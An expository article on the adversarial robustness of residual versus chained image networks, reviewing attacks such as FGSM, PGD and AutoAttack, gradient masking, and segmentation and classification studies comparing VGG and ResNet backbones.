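# Adversarial robustness of residual and chained networks, and the role of multiscale processing

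## Chained networks, residual networks and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. In image recognition, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. Carefully chosen shifts of a few brightness levels per pixel can make a neural network mislabel a photograph. Some network designs are more vulnerable than others, and two features that may explain the difference are shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, and processing at several scales. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) found an advantage for both, but left open why shortcut connections had one.

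### Two ways of stacking layers

A neural network for images computes its answer in layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. Most are convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across the array. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, usually follows. Write xₗ for the array that enters layer l, with x₀ the image itself. In a chained network,

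xₗ₊₁ = Fₗ(xₗ),

so each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. A residual network consists of blocks of two or three layers, each with a shortcut around it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ).

The layers inside a residual block compute only the difference between the block's output and its input. In the original design, a ReLU follows the addition, and when a block changes the array's size, the shortcut pads the block's input xₗ with zeros or multiplies it by a matrix. The original input therefore does not pass through the whole network unchanged. Each plain shortcut still adds an identity matrix to its block's derivative, which affects how a perturbation grows with depth.

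Shortcuts were introduced to solve a training problem unrelated to adversarial attacks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained chained networks on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The deeper network did worse, with 28.54% error at 34 layers against 27.94% at 18. With shortcuts, the deeper network did better, with 25.03% error at 34 layers against 27.88% at 18. These shortcuts added no parameters, so the chained and residual networks at each depth had the same width and number of weights and differed only in the shortcuts. Such a pair would be ideal for testing robustness.

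Arnab and colleagues instead compared networks built on VGG-16 and ResNet-101, which differ in many ways besides ResNet-101's shortcuts. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG-16, a chain of 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. ResNet-101 has one initial convolution, 33 residual blocks of three convolutions each, and one fully connected layer. The table lists the other differences between the two published designs. The parameter count for ResNet-101, the fully connected shares and the computation for VGG-16 were calculated from the published layer shapes.

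| | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 16 | 101 |
| Batch normalisation | none | after every convolution |
| Dropout | in the first two fully connected layers | none |
| Parameters | 138 million | about 44.5 million |
| Parameters in fully connected layers | about 124 million | about 2 million |
| Multiply-adds per image | about 15.5 billion | 7.6 billion |
| First filters | 3×3, applied at every pixel | 7×7, applied at every second pixel |
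| Later filters | 3×3 | 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1 in each block |
| Widest convolutional layer | 512 channels | 2,048 channels |
| Reduction of resolution | five max-pooling layers | one max-pooling layer, otherwise convolutions that skip positions |
| After the last convolution | three fully connected layers | an average over all positions, then one fully connected layer |
| Starting weights | partly copied from a trained 11-layer network | random |
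| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Weight decay (penalty on large weights) | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

Batch normalisation rescales each channel of activations to a standard mean and spread. Dropout switches off random units during training. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. Any of these might affect how a network responds to a perturbation. The number of weights and their distribution also differ. VGG-16 has three times as many weights as ResNet-101 overall, but about 90% of them are in its fully connected layers, and ResNet-101 has nearly three times as many in its convolutions. If ResNet-101 turns out to be more robust than VGG-16, the shortcut is only one of many possible explanations.

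### How small changes add up

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x such that the network classifies x + δ wrongly. "Small" needs a measure. The usual one for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and the attacker must keep it within a budget ε:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Some authors measure pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so the same budget appears as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. Researchers use this constraint for convenience. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that it matches real threats poorly, but argue that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too.

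Why such small changes should matter is easiest to see in a linear model, an example due to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x, the sum of each pixel value times a weight. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ. The attacker gets the largest shift by moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, δ = ε·sign(w), and the shift is then

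w·δ = ε Σ|wᵢ|.

If an attacker may change each of n pixel values by up to ε, and the average weight size is m, the score can shift by up to εmn. For a fixed ε, this shift grows in proportion to n. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker may move each value by 1/255, a single brightness level, the score can shift by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

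Deep networks are not linear, but over short distances a linear approximation often serves. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training drives down, for a network with weights θ on an image x with true label y. Its gradient ∇ₓL tells the attacker how the loss responds to each pixel, and so takes the place of w. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

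The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, so a stronger attack takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), or iterated FGSM:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value. Many versions repeat the search from several random starting points inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

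### Kinds of attack, and why a weak one misleads

The attacks above are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and changes the input to reduce the loss for that label, which reverses the sign in the formulas. Hitting a chosen label is harder for the attacker, so robustness to untargeted attacks is a stronger claim for a defender to make.

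Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it on another, hoping that the two share weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests because a network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. They add that the attack should be adaptive, meaning that its designer has studied the particular system to look for a way around it. For example, if a network merges predictions from several resized copies of an image, an adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through all the copies at once.

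Adaptive attacks matter because of gradient masking. A network masks its gradients when they are too small or too misleading to guide an attack, although adversarial perturbations still exist within the budget. Masking can be unintentional. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true label. As p approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and eventually the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant pushes p towards 1 without changing any decisions, so a network can look robust merely because its scores are large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a case of this among published defences. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, an iterated attack on the cross-entropy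 left one network with 79.67% accuracy. A more varied set of attacks with the same budget reduced it to 40.22%.

Comparisons of architectures are open to the same error. Two networks that differ in depth and normalisation may well also differ in the scale of their scores or the quality of their gradients, and we cannot distinguish these differences from a difference in robustness with a single gradient attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations as one cause of masking. By their criteria, an attack has probably got stuck if iterated attacks do not beat one-step attacks, white-box attacks do not beat transfer attacks, or attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not always succeed. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference relied on masked gradients.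 *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which seems better suited to networks that were not designed as defences.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, has become a standard test. It combines four attacks and counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that adjusts its own step size;
- the same method, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, on a loss that does not change when all the scores are rescaled;
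- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench was using AutoAttack to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

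AutoAttack's inventors offer it as a minimum test, and there is good evidence for treating it that way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences, most of which had survived tests that their designers considered adaptive. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate the search for an adaptive attack. A high score under AutoAttack is therefore less conclusive than a low one, which is firm evidence that a defence is weak.

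### Measuring robustness and training for it

The common measure for classification is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Semantic segmentation needs a different measure because the network assigns a label, such as road, car or person, to every pixel. The standard score is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the network and the true labels assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The network's score is the average over classes. Arnab and colleagues divide the IoU on attacked images by the IoU on clean images and call the result the IoU ratio.

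The ratio corrects for some networks being better to begin with, but it can reverse their ranking by IoU under attack. If one network falls from an IoU of 80% to 40% under attack, and another from 60% to 36%, the second has the higher ratio (60% against 50%), but the first still labels the attacked images better. Which is more robust depends on whether robustness is measured by the share of IoU a network keeps or by its IoU under attack.

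Both of these measures fix a perturbation budget in advance, so they cannot distinguish between networks when the budget is so large that every network scores near zero. The third common measure avoids this by finding the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, then reporting the mean or median over the test set. Two networks that both score zero at ε = 8/255 might differ fourfold on this measure. The search is harder, since the attacker has to shrink the perturbation as well as find one. All three measures tend to overestimate robustness because an attack can miss perturbations that exist.

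Everything so far applies to networks after standard training, on clean images only. Adversarial training is the main method for making a network more robust, and it changes what the network learns from. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels,

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the training data. In practice the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats, so that the perturbations keep pace with the network. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a cheaper version with FGSM, which gave clean and perturbed images equal weight in the loss. On handwritten digits it cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The version with PGD has held up better than most defences: Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it relied on masked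 gradients, and AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 only from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The same network labels 87.14% of clean images correctly, so even a defence that works leaves about half of its correct answers open to attack. The choice of attack during training matters as well. Tramèr and colleagues found that when the training attack fails to find adversarial perturbations reliably, the resulting network does not withstand stronger attacks.

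## The segmentation study that found residual networks more robust

Arnab and colleagues compared eight segmentation network designs, all with standard training. A segmentation network usually reuses the layers of an image classifier, called its backbone, and adds layers that turn the backbone's features into a label for every pixel. DilatedNet, SegNet and CRF-RNN used VGG-16 as their backbone, and PSPNet used ResNet-101. E-Net and ICNet, two small networks for real-time use, had custom backbones with many shortcuts. FCN8 and Deeplab v2 each came in two versions, one with VGG-16 and one with ResNet-101, and these two pairs are the closest the study came to a controlled test.

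The test images were 346 photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection of internet images with 21 classes, and 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, which has 19 classes and was taken with cameras mounted on cars. The study used four white-box attacks, the untargeted and targeted versions of one-step and iterated FGSM. The targeted versions pushed every pixel's prediction towards the class the network considered least probable. The budget ε doubled at each step from 0.25 to 32, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

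The iterated attacks took steps of size 1, and the number of steps was min(ε + 4, ⌈1.25ε⌉), a rule from earlier work on image classification. This gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 36 at ε = 32, but only two at ε = 1. At ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.5 there is a single step, so the iterated attack is the same as the one-step attack. Even with the ten steps at ε = 8, a pixel value ends at the edge of the budget only if at least nine steps go in the same direction, which leaves little room for the attack to reverse a step.

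### The same network with two backbones

In the CVPR 2018 version of the study, Arnab and colleagues concluded that networks with shortcuts are "inherently more robust than chain-like VGG-based networks". The table gives the IoU, in percent, of the two matched pairs and PSPNet on Pascal VOC at ε = 8.

| Network | Backbone | Clean | One-step untargeted | One-step targeted | Iterated untargeted | Iterated targeted |
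|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN8 | VGG-16 | 68.7 | 19.9 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| FCN8 | ResNet-101 | 68.8 | 32.0 | 36.8 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| Deeplab v2 | VGG-16 | 66.9 | 13.9 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Deeplab v2 | ResNet-101 | 73.3 | 27.7 | 25.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| PSPNet | ResNet-101 | 75.9 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.1 |

Both designs did better with ResNet-101 under all four attacks. The FCN8 pair gives the clearer comparison because its two versions are equally good on clean images, so the IoU and the IoU ratio rank them the same way. Under the iterated targeted attack, FCN8 kept 26.4% of its clean score with ResNet-101 and 15.2% with VGG-16.

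The margin is much wider under the one-step attacks. Arnab and colleagues point out that no network does well under the iterated targeted attack, which leaves less room for differences. This is true, but the ratio between the scores also shrinks. FCN8 scores 3.2 times as high with ResNet-101 as with VGG-16 after one targeted step, and 1.75 times as high after ten.

Another likely reason is that one-step attacks depend on the linear approximation. This approximation seems to hold well enough for FCN8 with VGG-16, since a single targeted step reduces the IoU to 11.4% and ten steps reduce it by only one more point. With ResNet-101, a single step leaves the IoU at 36.8%, and ten steps halve that. The residual network's gradient apparently changes more quickly as the input is perturbed. If so, part of ResNet-101's advantage under one-step attacks comes from the attack being weaker against it,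 even though harmful perturbations still exist.

The results at small budgets fit this reading. The linear approximation is most accurate over short distances, and there ResNet-101 loses its advantage over VGG-16 in FCN8. At ε = 0.25, the untargeted attack left FCN8 with an IoU of 55.9% using ResNet-101 and 55.7% using VGG-16. The targeted attack left 58.7% and 61.5%, so the chained network, VGG-16, did better. VGG-16 also did better under the iterated targeted attack at ε = 1, by 52.5% to 47.8%. Deeplab v2 kept a larger share of its clean score with ResNet-101 at every budget, but at ε = 0.25 the difference was less than two percentage points.

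PSPNet fits the general claim less well. It was the most accurate network on clean images, and it has the same backbone as the residual versions of FCN8 and Deeplab v2. Yet under the iterated untargeted attack at ε = 8, it kept 10.3% of its clean score, the smallest share of the nine networks compared, five of which had VGG backbones. The most robust network overall was a version of Deeplab v2 with ResNet-101 that processes the image at several scales.

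An attacker can choose whichever attack works best on each network, so it seems fairest to compare each network's lowest score across the four attacks. At ε = 8, FCN8 keeps 20.6% with ResNet-101 and 14.6% with VGG-16, while Deeplab v2 keeps 15.4% and 10.0% respectively. ResNet-101 still does better in both pairs, but only by five or six percentage points.

### Network size and the choice of dataset

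Mądry and colleagues had found that, among classifiers with standard training, those with the fewest parameters were the most vulnerable. Arnab and colleagues did not find this on Cityscapes, where they judged E-Net (1.5 MB), ICNet (30.1 MB) and DilatedNet (512.6 MB) about equally robust. DilatedNet had an advantage over both smaller networks only under the one-step attacks with ε of 4 or more. Its last group of layers improves its accuracy on clean images, but removing them made it slightly more robust.

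Some networks described as "about equally robust" differ widely, and their ranking can reverse with the attack. After one untargeted step at ε = 8, DilatedNet kept 21% of its clean score, E-Net 11% and ICNet 8%. Under the iterated targeted attack with the same budget, the order reversed, and ICNet kept 16%, E-Net 10% and DilatedNet 8%.

The result is only weak evidence that shortcuts can make up for small size. E-Net and ICNet both rely heavily on shortcuts, but the networks differ in nearly everything else, including how well their training matched the test. Arnab and colleagues halved the resolution of the Cityscapes images to fit them into memory. E-Net had trained on images of that size, whereas the others had trained on crops at full resolution. Halving the resolution lowered ICNet's clean IoU from 67.2% to 56.5% and DilatedNet's from 68.6% to 62.3%.

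In the matched pairs on Pascal VOC, ResNet-101 was more robust than VGG-16 both where it made the network much smaller and where it made it slightly larger, so the total number of parameters does not explain its advantage. FCN8 takes up 513.0 MB with VGG-16 and 162.9 MB with ResNet-101, while Deeplab v2 takes up 144.5 MB with VGG-16 and 168.4 MB with ResNet-101.

The dataset mattered more than the backbone in some of the tests. After a one-step untargeted attack at ε = 32, PSPNet kept 27.9% of its clean score on Pascal VOC and 2.5% on Cityscapes. Arnab and colleagues suggest that training on Cityscapes, whose images are less varied, may make a network's weights more vulnerable to one-step attacks. They also used the public PSPNet for Cityscapes but trained their own for Pascal VOC, one image at a time and with batch normalisation statistics fixed at ImageNet values. This difference can't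 explain the whole gap, because DilatedNet kept about 12% on Pascal VOC and 3% on Cityscapes, and they used public models of it for both datasets.

The Cityscapes results also suggest a problem with the attacks. At ε = 32, one targeted step reduced PSPNet's IoU to 1.9%, but 36 small steps reduced it only to 8.8%. By the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, the iterated attack probably got stuck. The step rule may be the reason. The one-step attack moves every pixel value by the full 32 levels, while the iterated attack ends up moving a value that far only if at least 34 of its 36 steps go in the same direction.

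The Cityscapes experiments included no matched pair of backbones. PSPNet was the only network there with a ResNet backbone, and its clean IoU was 12 points higher than any VGG network's. It kept more of its score than FCN8 with VGG-16 under the iterated attacks at ε = 8, but had a lower IoU than FCN8 under the one-step attacks at ε = 16 and 32, where both networks were close to failing completely.

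### An advantage that came from overconfidence

One of the eight designs, CRF-RNN, consists of FCN8 followed by a conditional random field (CRF), a stage that encourages pixels to take the same label when they are close together or similar in colour. CRF-RNN kept clearly more of its score than FCN8 under untargeted attacks, but not because it resisted perturbations. The natural guess had been that the CRF smoothed away their effects, since adversarial perturbations tend to look like fine-grained noise.

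Arnab and colleagues tested the guess by varying how strongly the CRF smoothed its output. More smoothing did not generally increase robustness. Robustness correlated instead with the network's confidence, measured as the probability of the top-scoring label averaged over pixels. This was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8. Confidence this high shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy, a known cause of gradient masking.

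Two further experiments confirmed that the CRF was masking gradients. Perturbations computed on plain FCN8 did more damage to CRF-RNN than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself, although a white-box attack should be stronger. Under targeted attacks, FCN8 and CRF-RNN were about equally robust. Targeted attacks use the loss against the least likely class, which is large and gives a strong gradient however confident the network is. Deeplab v2 behaved the same way when a CRF was added.

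The advantage of ResNet-101 passes some of these checks. Unlike the benefit of the CRF, it persists under targeted attacks. Transfer attacks also provide some reassurance. FCN8 with ResNet-101 kept 46.5% of its score under its own one-step untargeted attack at ε = 8, and 63.5% when the perturbations came from Deeplab v2 with the same backbone, so the white-box attack was stronger in this case, as expected.

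But Arnab and colleagues measured confidence only for FCN8 and CRF-RNN, and did not compare it between ResNet-101 and VGG-16. All the perturbations they transferred between backbone types came from a residual network, so they could not see whether perturbations from a chained network harm a residual network more than the residual network's own perturbations do. Overconfidence of the kind seen in the CRF is therefore unlikely to account for the whole margin. The tests do not rule out that ten small steps were a worse attack on ResNet-101 than on VGG-16.

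### What else changed with the backbone

Even if the margin is real, replacing VGG-16 with ResNet-101 changes far more than the shortcuts, and the study doesn't separate the effects. The VGG-16 version also isn't a pure chain, because FCN8 adds together predictions from three depths of its backbone in both versions, which lets some information bypass later layers.

The training data may also have differed. Arnab and colleagues trained FCN8 with VGG-16 on Pascal VOC plus additional annotated images, including some from MS-COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes. For the ResNet-101 version, they mention only Pascal VOC, but they may well have used the same data for both, since their general description of the dataset includes the extra images. They give no details of pretraining for either version.

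For Deeplab v2 they trained both versions with the original developers' code, which makes a difference in training procedure less likely, but the two versions still scored 6.4 points apart on clean images. Each score in both pairs comes from a single trained network, so it is hard to know how much of a five-point difference is chance, although the agreement between the two pairs is some evidence that it isn't all chance.

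The claim that residual networks are inherently more robust therefore goes further than two pairs of networks can support.

### Attacks designed for segmentation

To make a segmentation network fail completely, a single perturbation has to change the labels of a hundred thousand pixels or more. The attacks in the 2017 study followed the gradient of the cross-entropy summed over all pixels. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, worked out why this sum is a poor guide for an untargeted attack. Let p be the probability that the network gives to a pixel's true class, K the number of classes, and g the length of the gradient of that pixel's loss with respect to its class scores. Then

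K/(K−1) · (1−p)² ≤ g² ≤ (1−p)² + (1−p).

Both bounds grow as p falls. With the 21 classes of Pascal VOC, a pixel that the network still labels correctly with p = 0.99 has g of at most 0.10, while a pixel with p near zero, which the network already mislabels, has g of at least 1.02. At the level of the class scores, the mislabelled pixel therefore influences the attack at least ten times as strongly as the correctly labelled one. The loss keeps rising while the number of wrong labels hardly changes.

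The remedy is to shift weight towards the pixels that are still correct. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into two parts:

L = (1−λ) · (loss over correct pixels) + λ · (loss over wrong pixels), with λ = (t−1)/2T at step t of T.

At the first step, the attack counts only the pixels that the network classifies correctly. By the last step, it weights correct and misclassified pixels almost equally. Ignoring the misclassified pixels throughout does not work well, because some of them return to the correct label. Torr, who co-wrote the 2017 study, also worked on this attack.

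In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) replace the division of pixels into right and wrong with a continuous weight. They multiply each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted class probabilities and the true label, so the weight falls gradually as the prediction gets worse. They cite the attacks of Arnab and colleagues as an example of methods borrowed from classification that make too little use of the information at individual pixels.

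Croce and colleagues combined attacks using three losses in an ensemble called SEA and kept the most damaging result. The first loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose gradient shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches zero, while the gradient of cross-entropy grows. The second is a cross-entropy that leaves out pixels the model already misclassifies. The third also gives more weight to rare classes, because every class counts equally in the mean IoU.

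Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, went further and ran ten attacks on every image, including the SEA losses and two attacks of their own with 200 steps each. The table shows how PSPNet with standard training performed as the attacks became stronger. All the budgets are about 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, and the clean IoU is in brackets.

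| Test | Backbone | IoU on Pascal VOC | IoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnab and colleagues, 10 steps, untargeted | ResNet-101 | 7.8 (75.9) | 8.9 (74.4) |
| Gu and colleagues, PGD with 10 steps | ResNet-50 | 5.2 (76.6) | 1.0 (74.0) |
| Gu and colleagues, PGD with 100 steps | ResNet-50 | 3.4 (76.6) | 0.3 (74.0) |
| Halmosi and colleagues, ten attacks | ResNet-50 | 0.0 (68.9) | 0.0 (66.3) |

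The rows are only roughly comparable because the networks and image sizes differ, but the PGD rows do use the ordinary summed cross-entropy. Gu and colleagues started from a random point and took steps of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two and a half times as long as those of 2017. This alone brought PSPNet's score close to zero on Cityscapes, and the losses designed for segmentation removed most of the remaining score.

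Every network with standard training that Halmosi and colleagues tested had an IoU of 0.00% under the ten attacks, and fewer than one pixel in ten thousand kept its correct label. Besides PSPNet, these networks were DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 backbone and UPerNet with ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional backbone that also has shortcuts.

Much smaller budgets also suffice. On Pascal VOC, Croce and colleagues used SEA to reduce the IoU of a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone from 77.2% to 36.9% at ε = 0.25, 8.6% at ε = 0.5 and 0.6% at ε = 1, a change of one brightness level. In the 2017 study, the residual networks kept an IoU between 42% and 56% under the untargeted iterated attack at ε = 1, which ran for two steps.

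In December 2024, Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner still repeated the finding that residual networks are more robust than VGG networks, as background in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*. In their own tests, shortcuts gave little protection. They trained two residual segmentation networks on driving scenes and attacked them at ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 brightness levels. One step of FGSM reduced the IoU of FRRN from 50.3% to 5.4% and that of DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 from 39.4% to 8.3%. Ten steps of PGD reduced them to 0.4% and 1.0%.

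With standard training, the backbones can't be usefully ranked at ε = 8, because residual networks now score zero there and a chained network can't score lower. Halmosi and colleagues did not retest the FCN8 and Deeplab v2 pairs, so those residual networks might do slightly better, but the later results give no evidence of this.

A difference could still exist at budgets below one brightness level, where networks with standard training keep part of their clean score under attack. At ε = 0.5, after one untargeted step, both of the 2017 designs kept about 72% of their clean score with ResNet-101 and 66% with VGG-16. It is unknown whether this six-point gap would remain after a few hundred well-chosen steps. Even if it did, the practical benefit would be slight, since a small increase in the budget would eliminate it.

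### Adversarially trained segmentation networks

Adversarial training produced segmentation networks that looked far more robust, but here too most of the early results depended on the strength of the attack. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on Cityscapes with three-step PGD, and its IoU was 28.8% under a ten-step attack but 4.0% under a hundred steps. Training with seven steps made the network more robust to the longer attack, with IoUs of 26.0% and 22.8%. Generating the training perturbations with SegPGD gave 27.1% and 23.1%.

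These networks learned from equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, much as in the early experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues. That mixture appears to be a mistake for segmentation. Halmosi and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 this way with Gu and colleagues' code, and none of the resulting networks had an IoU above 0.02% under the ten attacks. DDC-AT, an earlier method that also mixes clean and perturbed images, did almost as badly. A DDC-AT network on Cityscapes had an IoU of 49.6% on clean images and 45.3% under one of the attacks, which used a small step size, but only 0.02% under all ten together.

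Training only on perturbed images did leave some robustness, but it greatly reduced the IoU on clean images. On Cityscapes, a PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained with SegPGD had an IoU of 20.3% under the ten attacks and a clean IoU of 31.2%, less than half the standard network's. Croce and colleagues avoided most of this loss on Pascal VOC by starting from a backbone that was already robust as an ImageNet classifier. Their UPerNet with ConvNeXt had an IoU of 75.9% on clean images and 34.6% under SEA at ε = 8.

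A network's training can affect its robustness far more than its design does. Croce and colleagues trained the same architecture, a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone, in two ways on ADE20K, a more difficult set of scenes. After adversarial training with a two-step attack, it labelled 0.8% of pixels correctly under SEA at ε = 1. After training that began with a robust backbone, it labelled 55.5% correctly under SEA at ε = 4. Changing the backbone in the 2017 study never made that large a difference.

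Rankings among adversarially trained networks can also change with the strength of the attack. On ADE20K, Croce and colleagues compared their ConvNeXt network with Segmenter, whose vision transformer backbone processes an image as a sequence of patches and also has shortcuts. At ε = 4 the two were nearly level, with ConvNeXt classifying 55.5% of pixels correctly and Segmenter 55.3%. At ε = 8 Segmenter was ahead, with 33.3% to ConvNeXt's 26.4%.

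The averaging method can matter as much as the budget. The usual IoU pools the pixels of each class over the whole test set before dividing, so large objects dominate it. Halmosi and colleagues also calculated the IoU for each image and averaged the results, which gives small objects more influence. The table compares two adversarially trained networks on Pascal VOC under Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks: the smaller ConvNeXt network from Croce and colleagues, and a PSPNet with ResNet-50 trained only on perturbed images from SegPGD.

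| | UPerNet, ConvNeXt | PSPNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| IoU pooled over images, clean | 72.1 | 23.3 |
| IoU pooled over images, attacked | 32.8 | 5.9 |
| IoU averaged per image, clean | 74.1 | 36.1 |
| IoU averaged per image, attacked | 13.2 | 13.3 |

Under attack, the ConvNeXt network's pooled IoU is more than five times PSPNet's. Their average per-image IoU is equal, because the attacks erase small objects from the ConvNeXt network's output while it still finds the large ones. The IoU ratio on the per-image scores would favour PSPNet, which keeps 37% of its clean score against the ConvNeXt network's 18%, but only because PSPNet's clean score is so poor. The two networks also differ in their starting weights, decoder and training attack, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the backbone under any of these measures.

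Halmosi and colleagues also did not test chained networks. They attacked 22 adversarially trained networks, 20 with ResNet-50 and two with ConvNeXt, and report that they lacked the resources to explore combinations of backbone, architecture and training settings. The natural follow-up to the 2017 comparison would be to run the same ten attacks on an adversarially trained FCN8 with VGG-16 and a matching one with ResNet-101.

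## VGG and ResNet compared on image classification

Experiments on image classifiers give conflicting results on whether VGG or ResNet is more robust. With standard training, VGG tolerates larger perturbations by one common measure, ResNet withstands more attacks by another, and the ranking can reverse under a stronger attack. The ranking hardly matters against a strong untargeted attack, because a perturbation budget of about one brightness level reduces the accuracy of both kinds of network to nearly zero.

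### The smallest perturbation that works

VGG was more robust than ResNet in the largest of the early comparisons, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, including AlexNet (an eight-layer chained network from 2012), two VGG networks and three ResNets. They drew 1,000 validation images and, for each network, excluded those it already misclassified. For each remaining image, they picked a random wrong label as the target and searched for the smallest ε at which iterated FGSM produced that label. The attack succeeded on nearly every image, so the networks differed only in how large the perturbation had to be.

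AlexNet needed the largest perturbations, and the VGG networks needed larger ones than the more accurate ResNets. Su and colleagues fitted a curve to the six networks on what they call the frontier, meaning that no other network beat them on both accuracy and perturbation size:

smallest ε = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻², with pixel values from 0 to 1.

VGG-16 labels 71.5% of clean images correctly, so ln(1 − 0.715) is −1.26 and the formula gives about 0.026. ResNet-v2-152, a 152-layer network with a revised ResNet design, labels 77.8% correctly, which gives about 0.018. The table applies the formula to all six networks, and its last two columns are fitted values, not measurements.

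| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Parameters (millions) | Fitted smallest ε | In brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9 | 60 | 0.038 | 9.6 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1 | 144 | 0.026 | 6.6 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5 | 138 | 0.026 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8 | 60.6 | 0.018 | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4 | 56.1 | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 82.7 | 88.9 | 0.011 | 2.8 |

By this formula, halving a network's error rate lowers the smallest ε by about 0.02. Su and colleagues describe that drop as roughly 60% of AlexNet's distortion, which would put AlexNet's measured value near 0.033 rather than the fitted 0.038, so the fitted values may be off by a tenth or more. The order of VGG-16 and ResNet-v2-152 doesn't depend on the fit, though, because both are on the frontier, where the less accurate of two networks must tolerate larger perturbations.

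Two other measures also rank VGG-16 as more robust than ResNet-v2-152. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack searches for the adversarial perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length, and its fitted value is about 60% higher for VGG-16. The CLEVER score, which estimates a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation without running an attack, is about 20% higher for VGG-16.

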